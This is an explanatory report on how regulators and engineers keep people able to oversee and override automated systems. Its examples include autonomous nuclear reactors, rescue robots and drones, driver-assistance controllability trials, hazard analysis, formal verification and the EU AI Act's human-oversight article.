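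American rules have started to allow for nuclear plants that rely less on their operators. A new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect in April 2026 and lets a plant set its number of licensed operators by analysis, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant can also qualify for lighter operator rules if it meets its safety criteria without relying on human action. "Credible human errors of commission or omission" must not make its safety features unavailable.

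Three Mile Island would have failed this test because its operators could turn off the cooling it needed. But the result depends on what the analyst considers credible. In 1978, an analyst might well have dismissed the idea that a trained crew would cut back emergency cooling during a leak, although one crew had already done it.

In May 2026 the NRC proposed another framework, Part 57, for small reactors with low potential consequences. *Part 57*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that broadly favours the idea, describes two entry conditions. The worst accident considered must not expose anyone off the site to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The reactor must also hold no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

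NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would let applicants design reactors for remote or autonomous operation. Where safety does not depend on operators, staff would work under a general licence, with the company's training programme replacing individual NRC licensing. The agency does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these plants, and it asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. Under NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a single construction permit could also cover many sites, including some within population centres.

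Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. This would work as long as faults arise one at a time. But identical reactors share software and design errors, so a single fault could affect all of them together, and one person could not diagnose 20 reactors at once. A fleet operator is acceptable only if every reactor can stay safe without the operator.

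The Breakthrough Institute wants the NRC to explain how an owner would demonstrate that independence and maintain it over the plant's life, and what would replace resident inspectors. The question about maintenance is a good one, because the breakers at Salem met their design requirements until poor upkeep wore them out. Operators on site then shut the reactor down by hand. At an unstaffed plant, a person could do that only through a communications link, which might fail in the same storm or cyberattack that caused the emergency. Some designs would not need control rods to drop, because the chain reaction dies down by itself as the fuel heats up, but each applicant has to prove this for its own reactor.

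An executive order requires the NRC to issue the final Part 57 rule by 23 November 2026. In October the agency finalised a different rule, on using data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes it as the first major reactor rule completed under that order. Part 57 was then still a proposal, and its provisions on remote operation could change.

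## How do rescuers share control with the robots and drones they send in?

A rescue robot needs its communications link all the time, whereas an unstaffed reactor would need one mainly when something went wrong. The robot works in places where concrete, steel and distance weaken the signal. Its operator watches through cameras from somewhere safe, and can't feel the tracks slip or hear the floor crack.

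A car's automation protects the people in and around the car, but a rescue robot responds to an emergency outside itself. It carries nobody, and its owners may accept losing it to save a life. Stopping is therefore easier than in most of the earlier cases, since a tracked robot can wait in the rubble and a drone can hover until its battery runs low. But stopping interrupts the search, so rescuers want the robot to keep working when the operator can't see or command it.

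### What one second of delay costs

If a drone is flying through a warehouse at 5 m/s and its radio link takes half a second in each direction, the operator sees a fallen beam half a second late, and the command to stop takes another half-second to arrive. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the drone moves 5 metres between filming the beam and receiving the command.

A real operator also needs time to react, and the drone needs room to brake. With a round-trip delay T, a reaction time r and a braking deceleration a, the drone stops after travelling

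d = v(T + r) + v² / 2a.

If T and r are both one second and the drone brakes at 5 m/s², this comes to 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 metres. In dust that hides everything beyond 5 metres, the operator could fly no faster than about 2.2 m/s. An onboard system with the same visibility and a reaction time of a tenth of a second could fly at about 6.5 m/s, nearly three times as fast.

Delay also makes steering unstable. An operator who turns the robot and sees no response may turn it further, then overcorrect. Boston Engineering (2022), a company that evaluated rescue robots for the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that emergency responders typically work in short steps when the link is good and pause when it isn't, which is safe but slow.

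### How much the operator does

Operators can give commands at several levels of detail.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Steers with a joystick or sets each joint | Carries out each command |
| Assisted movement | Drags the hand of an on-screen robot to where it should go | Works out how to move its joints |
| Waypoints and templates | Marks a destination, or lays a model of a valve over the real one on screen | Plans the route or the grasp and carries it out |
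| Autonomy with approval | Checks a proposed plan, corrects it and releases it | Proposes the plan, then carries it out |

The arrangements lower in the table need fewer messages, so delay affects them less. A drone needs one message to fly to a point 50 metres away, but an operator steering it there by hand needs a working link the whole time. However, with fewer messages, the robot acts for longer on what the operator believed when sending the last one.

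Operator approval protects against bad plans only while the operator can still check them. If a robot must wait for approval of every footstep, a lost connection stops it. If one approval covers the whole journey, the robot can continue without a connection, but nobody will review what it does when it meets something unexpected.

### An aircraft that waits for its pilot

A drone approaching another aircraft may not have time to wait for its pilot's commands. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, Tabassum and Bai (2021) describe software that decides how long the drone can wait. They assume a round-trip communication delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds and an unmanned aircraft flying at 55 m/s, much faster than the small drones that rescuers usually carry. If another aircraft approaches head-on at 100 m/s, the two get 1,550 metres closer during a 10-second delay.

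The software has to keep the aircraft "well clear" of others. For each second of waiting, its planning calculation gives a score of

1 − min(1220 / h, 122 / z),

where h is the predicted horizontal distance in metres at the closest approach and z is the difference in height. An immediate avoidance manoeuvre scores zero. If h is 2,440 metres and z is 61, waiting scores 0.5, so the software prefers to wait. If h falls to 610 metres, waiting scores −1 and the software prefers to manoeuvre.

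The calculation also allows for random changes in the other aircraft's speed, height and direction. Tabassum and Bai use it to prepare a map that gives a waiting time for each situation, mostly between 5 and 10 seconds. During the flight, the software applies these rules:

1. If no command has arrived, the aircraft holds its course as long as the map allows at least four seconds of waiting and the software predicts no loss of safe distance. Otherwise the onboard system takes over.
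2. If a delayed command arrives and is still safe, the aircraft carries it out.
3. If the command is no longer safe, the onboard system looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a sharper left turn. If there is none, it tries the opposite direction in the same plane, and then any safe manoeuvre.

The last rule avoids the danger of averaging two steering commands, because the aircraft always flies one complete manoeuvre. The rule depends on how long the aircraft can wait, unlike the earlier method for switching authority between a person and a machine, which depends on how likely the person is to override.

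The waiting time in the map is an average over the paths that lead to a loss of safe distance, so some aircraft would lose that distance sooner. The separate prediction in the first rule is meant to catch those cases.

Tabassum and Bai simulated 10,000 encounters of four minutes each. With varying delays, the new software cut the number of times the onboard system took over for lack of a command from 87,153 to 10,278. The number of pilot commands that arrived in time rose by 16%. They also report that the onboard system no longer overrode any available pilot command, compared with 7,564 times without the software. But it replaced 68,019 unsafe commands, about 7% of the commands received, with its own versions, and a pilot might well regard these replacements as overrides too.

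No version of the simulation produced a near collision. With the software, aircraft lost safe distance in fewer encounters but appear to have spent slightly longer too close overall, about 7.5 minutes in 667 hours compared with 6.3 without it. Tabassum and Bai call this risk "remote" on the FAA's scale, but they get that rating by dividing the share of time spent too close by the number of hours simulated, so simulating twice as many hours would halve the result without changing the actual risk.

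The pilots were also simulated, and they chose their manoeuvres with the help of avoidance software, which may have made their choices easier to match than a real pilot's. The aircraft strayed an average of about 1,690 metres from their routes with or without the new software. The study shows that a pilot can stay involved with little loss of safety, but not that the pilot's involvement improved the flight. The case for waiting is strongest when the pilot has information the aircraft lacks, for example that a rescue helicopter is about to take off.

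### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The most detailed comparison of how people operate rescue robots comes from a competition that DARPA held in Pomona, California, in June 2015. The nuclear accident at Fukushima had shown how hard it is to operate robots inside a damaged plant over a poor communications link. Each team had an hour to guide a robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. According to The Robot Report, three of the 23 teams completed all eight.

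DARPA restricted the link between operators and robots for parts of its Robotics Challenge course, but kept open a slow line of 9,600 baud, or roughly 1,200 bytes a second. At that speed, a 100-kilobyte picture would take more than 80 seconds to send, while thirty joint angles of two bytes each would take a twentieth of a second. So some teams kept the last good picture on screen and used the joint angles that still arrived to move a "ghost" of the robot through it. The team from IHMC, a Florida research institute, turned a valve this way.

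The method fails if the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong or the scene has changed. Boston Engineering saw robots carry out the full motion of gripping a valve when the valve was beside the hand.

In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) studied the control rooms of the 20 teams that agreed to take part. No robot worked without its operators. Teams automated the parts they could rehearse, such as the arm movement that turns a valve, and left people to identify the valve and mark its position. On the rough terrain, operators adjusted individual footsteps, and the task took 7 minutes 40 seconds on average. Robots on wheels or tracks could instead push through a pile of debris, which took 4 minutes 47 seconds.

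DARPA had designed the restricted link to favour autonomy, but Boston Engineering found little correlation between how much autonomy a team used and how well it did. Successful teams used very different amounts. Of the interface techniques it compared, only simulating a movement on screen before carrying it out was linked to a statistically significant difference in success. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that didn't, but this may be partly because better teams were more likely to use simulation.

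The robot's shape also mattered. Robots that could stand without balancing never fell while handling objects, and they completed the door task every time they were able to try it, compared with 80% for robots that had to balance. Teams lost ten minutes when their robot fell, so some of the difference between teams had little to do with how they shared control.

Operators made many of the worst mistakes. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected the teams' own reports and found that each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. They blame the time pressure operators were under, and found no evidence that the robots fell because they moved too fast. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how an operator on the German team NimbRo triggered the wrong motion through an interface with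 no protection against dangerous commands.

Atkeson's own team had a monitor that estimated when the robot was about to lose its balance. When the robot caught its head on a door frame in rehearsal, the monitor kept both its feet on the ground. When the robot nearly pushed itself over while drilling, the monitor froze it, and the operator then moved it back manually. This resembles run-time assurance, except that the backup only has to keep the robot safe until a person can act. It worked because the robot could stand still safely, whereas a robot that froze with one foot in the air would fall.

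Atkeson and colleagues want interfaces with few choices and a very large stop button. They also found that operators wanted to control the robot at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them. An interface can offer both few choices and many levels of control only if it hides the detailed controls until the operator needs them, and an operator under pressure may then struggle to find them.

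Teams knew the exact dimensions of most objects beforehand, so the templates worked better than they would in an unfamiliar building. The surprise tasks are a better guide to the difficulty. DARPA announced each one only the day before, and moving a plug from one socket to another took more than 11 minutes on average. No team that dropped the plug was seen trying to pick it up again.

### Evidence since the competition

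Robots now need much less guidance from their operators. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes IHMC's progress from eight tasks in an hour under close teleoperation to a robot that goes through doors by itself in tens of seconds. This is IHMC's account of its own robot, and going through a door is not the same as working in a disaster. Still, an operator who can look away for tens of seconds could supervise more than one robot.

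There is much less field evidence on shared control. Many American police and fire departments send a drone ahead of their crews, a practice that police in Chula Vista, California, began in 2018. An officer in a control room flies the drone by camera. Departments usually publish how soon the drone arrived and how many calls were resolved without a patrol car. Neither figure measures how often the link failed or the pilot had to correct the automation.

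Flying a drone out of sight near other aircraft is dangerous. During the Los Angeles fires in January 2025, the pilot of a privately owned drone flew it more than 2 km away and lost sight of it. The drone hit a firefighting aeroplane and made a hole in its wing, but the aeroplane landed safely.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search missions with real robots, adapted from a DARPA competition held underground. It compares missions in which operators could direct the robots with missions in which they could only watch. One operator reported seeing a robot in dangerous positions. In one autonomous run, a robot got hooked on a piece of equipment and someone had to use the emergency stop immediately. Yet some operators thought the robots might not need them, because the robots chose sensible routes. These observations are compatible if people are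 useful mainly in the few minutes when something goes wrong.

At Fukushima in 2011, a tracked robot called Quince lost its communication cable inside a reactor building and never came out. Radio would have removed the need for a cable, but the thick concrete walls would have interfered with the signal. A robot sent into such a place needs at least enough autonomy to retrace its path until the link returns.

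### Rules for emergency-service drones

In the United States, the ordinary rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. A police or fire department can also fly under a separate authorisation for government aircraft, and is then responsible for checking its own pilots and equipment. Either way, the FAA mostly approves an operation in a particular place rather than the design of the drone.

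In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, including flights for public safety. Under the proposal, a person would oversee a highly automated drone rather than steer it. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) cites an FAA projection that flights beyond the pilot's sight will be routine by 2027. Much of the evidence for safety would then concern the drone's ability to avoid other aircraft by itself, rather than the pilot's skill.

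The European Union's aviation law leaves out police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights, so each member state sets its own rules for them. A fire service allowed to fly a drone out of its pilot's sight in one country may therefore need different permission to help with a flood across the border.

### Standard tests for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has led work on more than 50 tests for ground, air and water robots, which the standards body ASTM International adopts. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* explains that each test has a cheap apparatus that anyone can build, a set procedure, a measure of success and a definition of failure. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) describes a dexterity test in which the operator uses the robot's gripper to touch or insert a peg into oversized holes. The operator can't see the robot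 directly but stays within radio range.

An expert supplied by the maker repeats each task 10, 20 or 30 times, depending on how many attempts fail. The usual aim is to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. By the standard calculation, a robot that succeeds only 80% of the time has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of ten successes in a row. Ten out of ten therefore shows the required reliability with 89% confidence. The number of failures a robot can have and still pass is:

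| Repetitions | Failures allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 |

An 80% success rate is a modest standard. If a rescue needs five different tasks in a row and the robot succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes all five only about a third of the time. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence would take about 300 consecutive successes. NIST lets the organisation paying for the tests choose a stricter target.

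A good result on a NIST test shows that a particular robot, with an expert operator, can repeat a known task under stated conditions. It doesn't show that the robot can do the task in an unfamiliar building, or that the operator will notice a bad situation in time. NIST says the tests are not meant to surprise anybody and encourages people to practise them. It also varies conditions such as light and water one at a time, so a robot that copes with darkness and a wet floor separately may still fail in a dark, wet corridor.

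NIST standardizes the tests but sets no specification that a robot must meet, so a test result is not an approval. Buyers decide what score they need, and by NIST's count they have used the ground tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots.

The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) describes a test of a drone's radio links in which the pilot flies along a line with a marker every 100 metres. At each marker, testers record the quality of the connection and the video. If both are good enough, the pilot turns, climbs, moves the camera and tries to read a target. The test ends when both links fail, the drone will not fly further or it reaches the end of the 1,200-metre range. The result shows how far away the pilot can still do useful work, but a straight flight over a military drop zone is a poor guide to the signal behind a concrete wall.

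The same apparatus can measure people. Operators have 5 or 10 minutes for each task, and NIST compares their success rate with that of the maker's expert. If the expert completes 20 tasks and a firefighter completes 10, the firefighter scores 50%, which is "proficient" (40% to 79%) in NIST's example categories. But the score depends on the robot as well as the person. If awkward controls limit the expert to six tasks, a firefighter who completes three also scores 50%.

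In NIST's tests for small drones, pilots hold position, climb, turn and land within 30 cm of a mark while lining up the camera with targets in buckets. NIST developed them partly because American remote pilots take only a written exam for their Part 107 licence, with no practical test of whether they can keep control of the aircraft.

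## Can tests show that a person and a machine are safe together?

NIST's tests measure an operator and a robot together, but the operators can practise the tasks beforehand. A carmaker has to judge how ordinary drivers would react to a fault they have never seen and don't expect. It does this by rating controllability, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid harm when a system malfunctions.

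### How controllability sets the demands on a part

ISO 26262 is the international standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Under it, the maker rates each hazard for the severity of the injuries, how often drivers are in a situation where the hazard would be dangerous, and controllability. Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, from A (the least demanding) to D. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the part and how rarely its hardware may fail dangerously. The table shows how controllability changes the level when the hazard could kill and the situation is common.

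| Controllability | Drivers who would avoid harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% | D |

If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, they drive 400 million hours in total. Level C allows about one dangerous hardware failure in 10 million hours, so up to 40 cars a year would have the fault. If 90% of drivers cope, four of those faults cause harm. Level D allows one failure in 100 million hours, so there would be at most four harmful faults a year even if no driver copes. The standard therefore accepts a part that fails ten times as often if 90% of drivers can cope with the failure. If only 70% actually cope, the level C part causes harm 12 times a year instead of four.

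Engineers usually choose the controllability class by judgement. According to *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022), this was reasonable because cars changed gradually and their controls had stayed much the same for a century. Engineers could then turn the judgement into a limit on the machine. For example, an engine controller might have to keep the car from exceeding the acceleration the driver asks for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than a second. After that second the car is going about 5 km/h faster than the driver intended, and the driver can still brake or lift off the accelerator.

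Monkhouse argues that automation undermines these ratings, because they assume a driver who is always in control and knows what the car is doing. When American government analysts rated the unexpected loss of a lane-centring system, they gave the same system level B if the driver was engaged and level D if not.

Outsiders can rarely check such ratings because makers don't normally publish them. *Estimation of Controllability Based on Driver Behavior* (2014) notes that ISO 26262 describes no specific method for choosing a controllability class, and looks for an objective one, using brakes that give too little assistance as its example. For motorcycles, *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (2015) has expert riders rate three hazardous events in tests on real vehicles. Experts are probably safer on a faulty motorcycle than novices, but they have to guess how a novice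 would cope.

Many dangerous interventions happen without any fault. A radar working as designed can still mistake a bridge for a lorry and trigger sudden braking. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these errors, but the driver has to cope with the same braking whichever standard applies.

### What 20 drivers can show

In a typical trial, drivers who don't know its purpose use the car on a test track or in a simulator, and the testers trigger a fault. Drivers pass if they avoid a crash. On a track, the testers use soft targets, or check whether the driver reacted before the last moment when braking or steering could have prevented a crash.

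A European code of practice for driver assistance accepts 20 passes from 20 drivers as evidence for class C2. If a share p of all drivers would cope, the chance that n drivers picked at random all cope is pⁿ. The weakest system that a perfect result can rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is only 5%, so

p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 drivers, p is 0.86. A perfect result is therefore compatible with a system that one driver in seven can't control, although class C2 is supposed to mean that at least nine in ten can. The table gives the same calculation for other results, using the standard method for trials with failures.

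| Result of the trial | Share of drivers who cope, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 drivers, no failures | At least 69% |
| 20 drivers, no failures | At least 86% |
| 29 drivers, no failures | At least 90% |
| 30 drivers, 1 failure | At least 85% |
| 59 drivers, 4 failures | At least 85% |
| 299 drivers, no failures | At least 99% |
| 2,995 drivers, no failures | At least 99.9% |

Eight drivers tried the shared steering that Marcano and colleagues designed for overtaking and for avoiding motorcycles. Seven were men, and six had already used driver assistance. Even if all eight had avoided every collision, nearly a third of drivers might still fail with the system.

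A trial for class C1 would need 299 drivers with no failures, or 473 with one failure. Even if 99.9% of drivers could cope, a trial of 299 would have about a one in four chance of at least one failure. Makers therefore tend to rely on expert judgement for C1, so trials are least common for the class that assumes the most drivers can cope.

A maker can also get a misleading pass by repeating a small trial. A system that 90% of drivers can control passes a 20-driver trial 12% of the time, but a maker that ran the trial five times would have a nearly even chance of passing at least once. The number of drivers and trials has to be fixed in advance, and failed trials have to be reported.

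### Why participants may not behave like owners

The arithmetic assumes that people in the trial behave like people on the road. But volunteers usually expect something to happen, as in the takeover experiments, and are more likely to be rested and curious about the car than an owner on the way home.

Researchers can surprise each participant only once, and in those experiments drivers responded a second faster the second time. Testing 30 drivers ten times each therefore gives much less information than testing 300 drivers once each, so a 299-driver trial needs 299 different people.

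A trial can't reproduce months in which nothing goes wrong. An owner might use motorway automation for hundreds of hours before it makes a dangerous mistake, whereas a trial participant has usually used it for less than an hour. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf write that safety drivers supervising automated cars in road tests pay less attention as the cars improve, because they rarely need to intervene. They may also mistake a real warning sign for a false alarm.

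Bloomfield and colleagues also point out a selection effect. Engineers correct the errors that safety drivers notice and report, so the errors that remain are increasingly ones that people find hard to notice. Fewer interventions may therefore mean that the car is safer, that the drivers are missing more errors, or both. To tell these apart, someone has to search the recordings for errors that the safety drivers missed.

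### Simulators and real roads

Simulators lack real danger, but the few direct comparisons with real driving are fairly encouraging about rankings and less so about exact times.

In 2017, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla Model S on a public motorway. Each car prompted its driver to hand over or resume control when there was no danger. Drivers generally resumed control faster on the road, where moving traffic gave them reason to be quicker, but the two sets of times were strongly correlated. A simulator could therefore help a designer choose the better of two warnings, but relying on its times could lead to a wrong conclusion about whether seven seconds is long enough to resume control. The comparison can't show how the two settings differ when a crash is imminent.

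In 2000, McGehee, Mazzae and Baldwin studied how drivers responded to an emergency in cars without automation. Another car pulled out in front of the participants at a junction, either in a simulator or on a test track. The average time to brake was 2.2 seconds in the simulator and 2.3 on the track, but drivers lifted off the accelerator about 0.3 seconds earlier in the simulator. Simulated danger can evidently produce realistic braking when drivers are already in control. Neither study addresses whether it does so after drivers have spent an hour watching the automation.

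Testing on real roads is more realistic than testing in a simulator, but triggering a serious fault in traffic is unsafe. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* proposes that, early in development, drivers try a simulated hands-free system on real roads. This can show where drivers look and whether they misunderstand their role, but testers still need a track or a simulator to study sudden failures.

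### Finding hazards by analysis

Trials test only the situations that somebody has thought of. To find others, engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a series of component failures. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then work out how each dangerous case could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

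STPA finds problems even when every part works. For example, a driver may start to steer round a fallen load while the lane centring pulls the car back, although both are doing their tasks correctly. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) used STPA to help derive 47 functional safety requirements for lane centring and 26 additional ones.

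Monkhouse adapted STPA because analysts usually put the driver at the top of the diagram, as though the driver were in charge of the automation. Her version begins with a list of driving tasks, such as keeping to the lane or avoiding obstacles. For each task, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping it safe. Each role can belong to the driver, the automation or both, so the list shows where control is shared.

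She sorts the causes of accidents in shared control into four types, with examples from her analysis of a motorway assistant that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong command | The camera misreads the lane markings, and the car steers out of its lane |
| Wrong response by the car | The driver and the automation steer at the same time, and the car turns too far |
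| Wrong belief | The driver sees an obstacle far ahead, feels the wheel move, and assumes that the automation is steering round it |
| Too little time | The car asks the driver to take over, and the startled driver is slow to choose between braking and changing lane |

The last two types involve no fault in the car, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would miss them. They also lead to specific requirements. In one of Monkhouse's scenarios, the driver accidentally nudges the wheel and switches off the automatic steering. The maker therefore has to specify how hard and for how long a driver must turn the wheel to switch it off, and make it obvious whether the automation is steering.

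STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this would happen, and it depends on the analysts' imagination. It can establish that the driver needs to notice that the steering has switched off, but not that a green light on the dashboard is enough. Monkhouse carried out three of her four case studies herself and the fourth with engineers from Oxbotica, a company that develops automated vehicles. She considers the method a proof of concept that working engineers still have to test.

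### Proofs that include a person

Formal verification goes further than STPA by checking every state that a model can reach. Engineers describe the system mathematically and state a property that must always hold. A program called a model checker then either confirms the property or finds a sequence of events that violates it. For shared control, engineers must also model the person.

A simple model of the driver who nudges the wheel records whether the automation is steering and whether the driver believes it is, which gives four combinations. The dangerous one is when the automation isn't steering but the driver thinks it is. In this example, the car chimes when the automation switches off, and the property to prove is that the dangerous combination never lasts more than two seconds. The checker confirms this property if the modelled driver always notices the chime within a second. If the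 driver can miss the chime, the checker returns a sequence that leads to a crash, in which the driver switches the automation on, nudges the wheel, misses the chime and reaches a bend.

The proof therefore depends on what the modelled driver can do. If the driver can do anything, it will sometimes steer into a wall and no design will pass, but if it never makes mistakes, bad designs will pass. Engineers have to choose which mistakes are plausible, and the checker can't verify their choice. They can instead give each mistake a probability, but to show that drivers miss the chime less than 1% of the time, they would again need to test 299 surprised drivers.

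Formal methods can still find mismatches between a machine and what its users expect. In 2002, the computer scientist John Rushby used a model checker on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In an earlier incident, a pilot had adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the autopilot's instruction to level off, and the aircraft climbed past its assigned altitude. Rushby modelled the autopilot and, in simplified form, what a pilot would expect it to do, and the checker found a sequence of events in which the two differed. He did not need to estimate human reliability, because a design that contradicts a reasonable expectation is worth changing however rarely it causes trouble.

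### Components that learn

Learned components make all these methods harder to apply. As in aviation, engineers can't read a neural network's rules in its code. Its mistakes may also seem arbitrary to drivers, who then can't learn when to be careful. An update can change those mistakes, so a trial with 299 drivers is evidence only about the version they drove.

The main guidance for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024 that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers who follow it are expected to set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the component after release. Aviation regulators have proposed a similar approach, called learning assurance.

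ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls on machines, has a counterpart to controllability. If a person could avoid the hazard, the required reliability of the control drops by one level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions across industries. It distinguishes AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it is only advisory.

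The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. Makers may argue that this excludes components that stop learning before sale. These documents focus much more on whether the learned component works than on whether a person could correct it.

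### Does an override mean that someone can use it?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, and override or stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

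These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in gas and electricity supply or software that dispatches emergency services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under its approval laws for cars and aircraft.

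Article 14 sets no time limit for an override. Suppose a learned system controls the pressure in a gas network, and a wrong command would bring the pressure to a dangerous level in four minutes. The alarm sounds after one minute, the operator needs three more to understand the problem, and the stop takes another minute to have an effect. The stop button works, but the stop takes effect after five minutes, which is one minute too late. Nuclear regulators would catch this because they compare the time available with the time required, and a regulator could ask for the same comparison under Article 14.

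Having enough time doesn't guarantee that a driver will respond either. In a 2018 track study by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them, but 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Although they could have braked or steered at any moment, many apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

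This experiment is the best evidence that requiring an override isn't enough, since the driver had one, knew how to use it and was looking at the danger. It also suggests that awareness of over-reliance, which Article 14 calls for, may not prevent it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a study of medical software in which the automation still led people into errors, although they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they didn't trust the system.

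People who oversee a reliable system also get little practice, as Bainbridge warned. If the system makes one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions and a person reviews 200 a day, they will see one about every 50 working days. An organisation could insert deliberate errors to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch, as airports do when they project images of weapons into baggage scans. Inserting errors would be easy to do with reviewers at a desk, but much more dangerous with a driver at 120 km/h.

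The Act requires makers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Makers could include the override in these tests, though Article 14 doesn't oblige them to. For example, they could require that 29 operators who don't expect a fault all stop the system in time, which would support a success rate of at least 90%.
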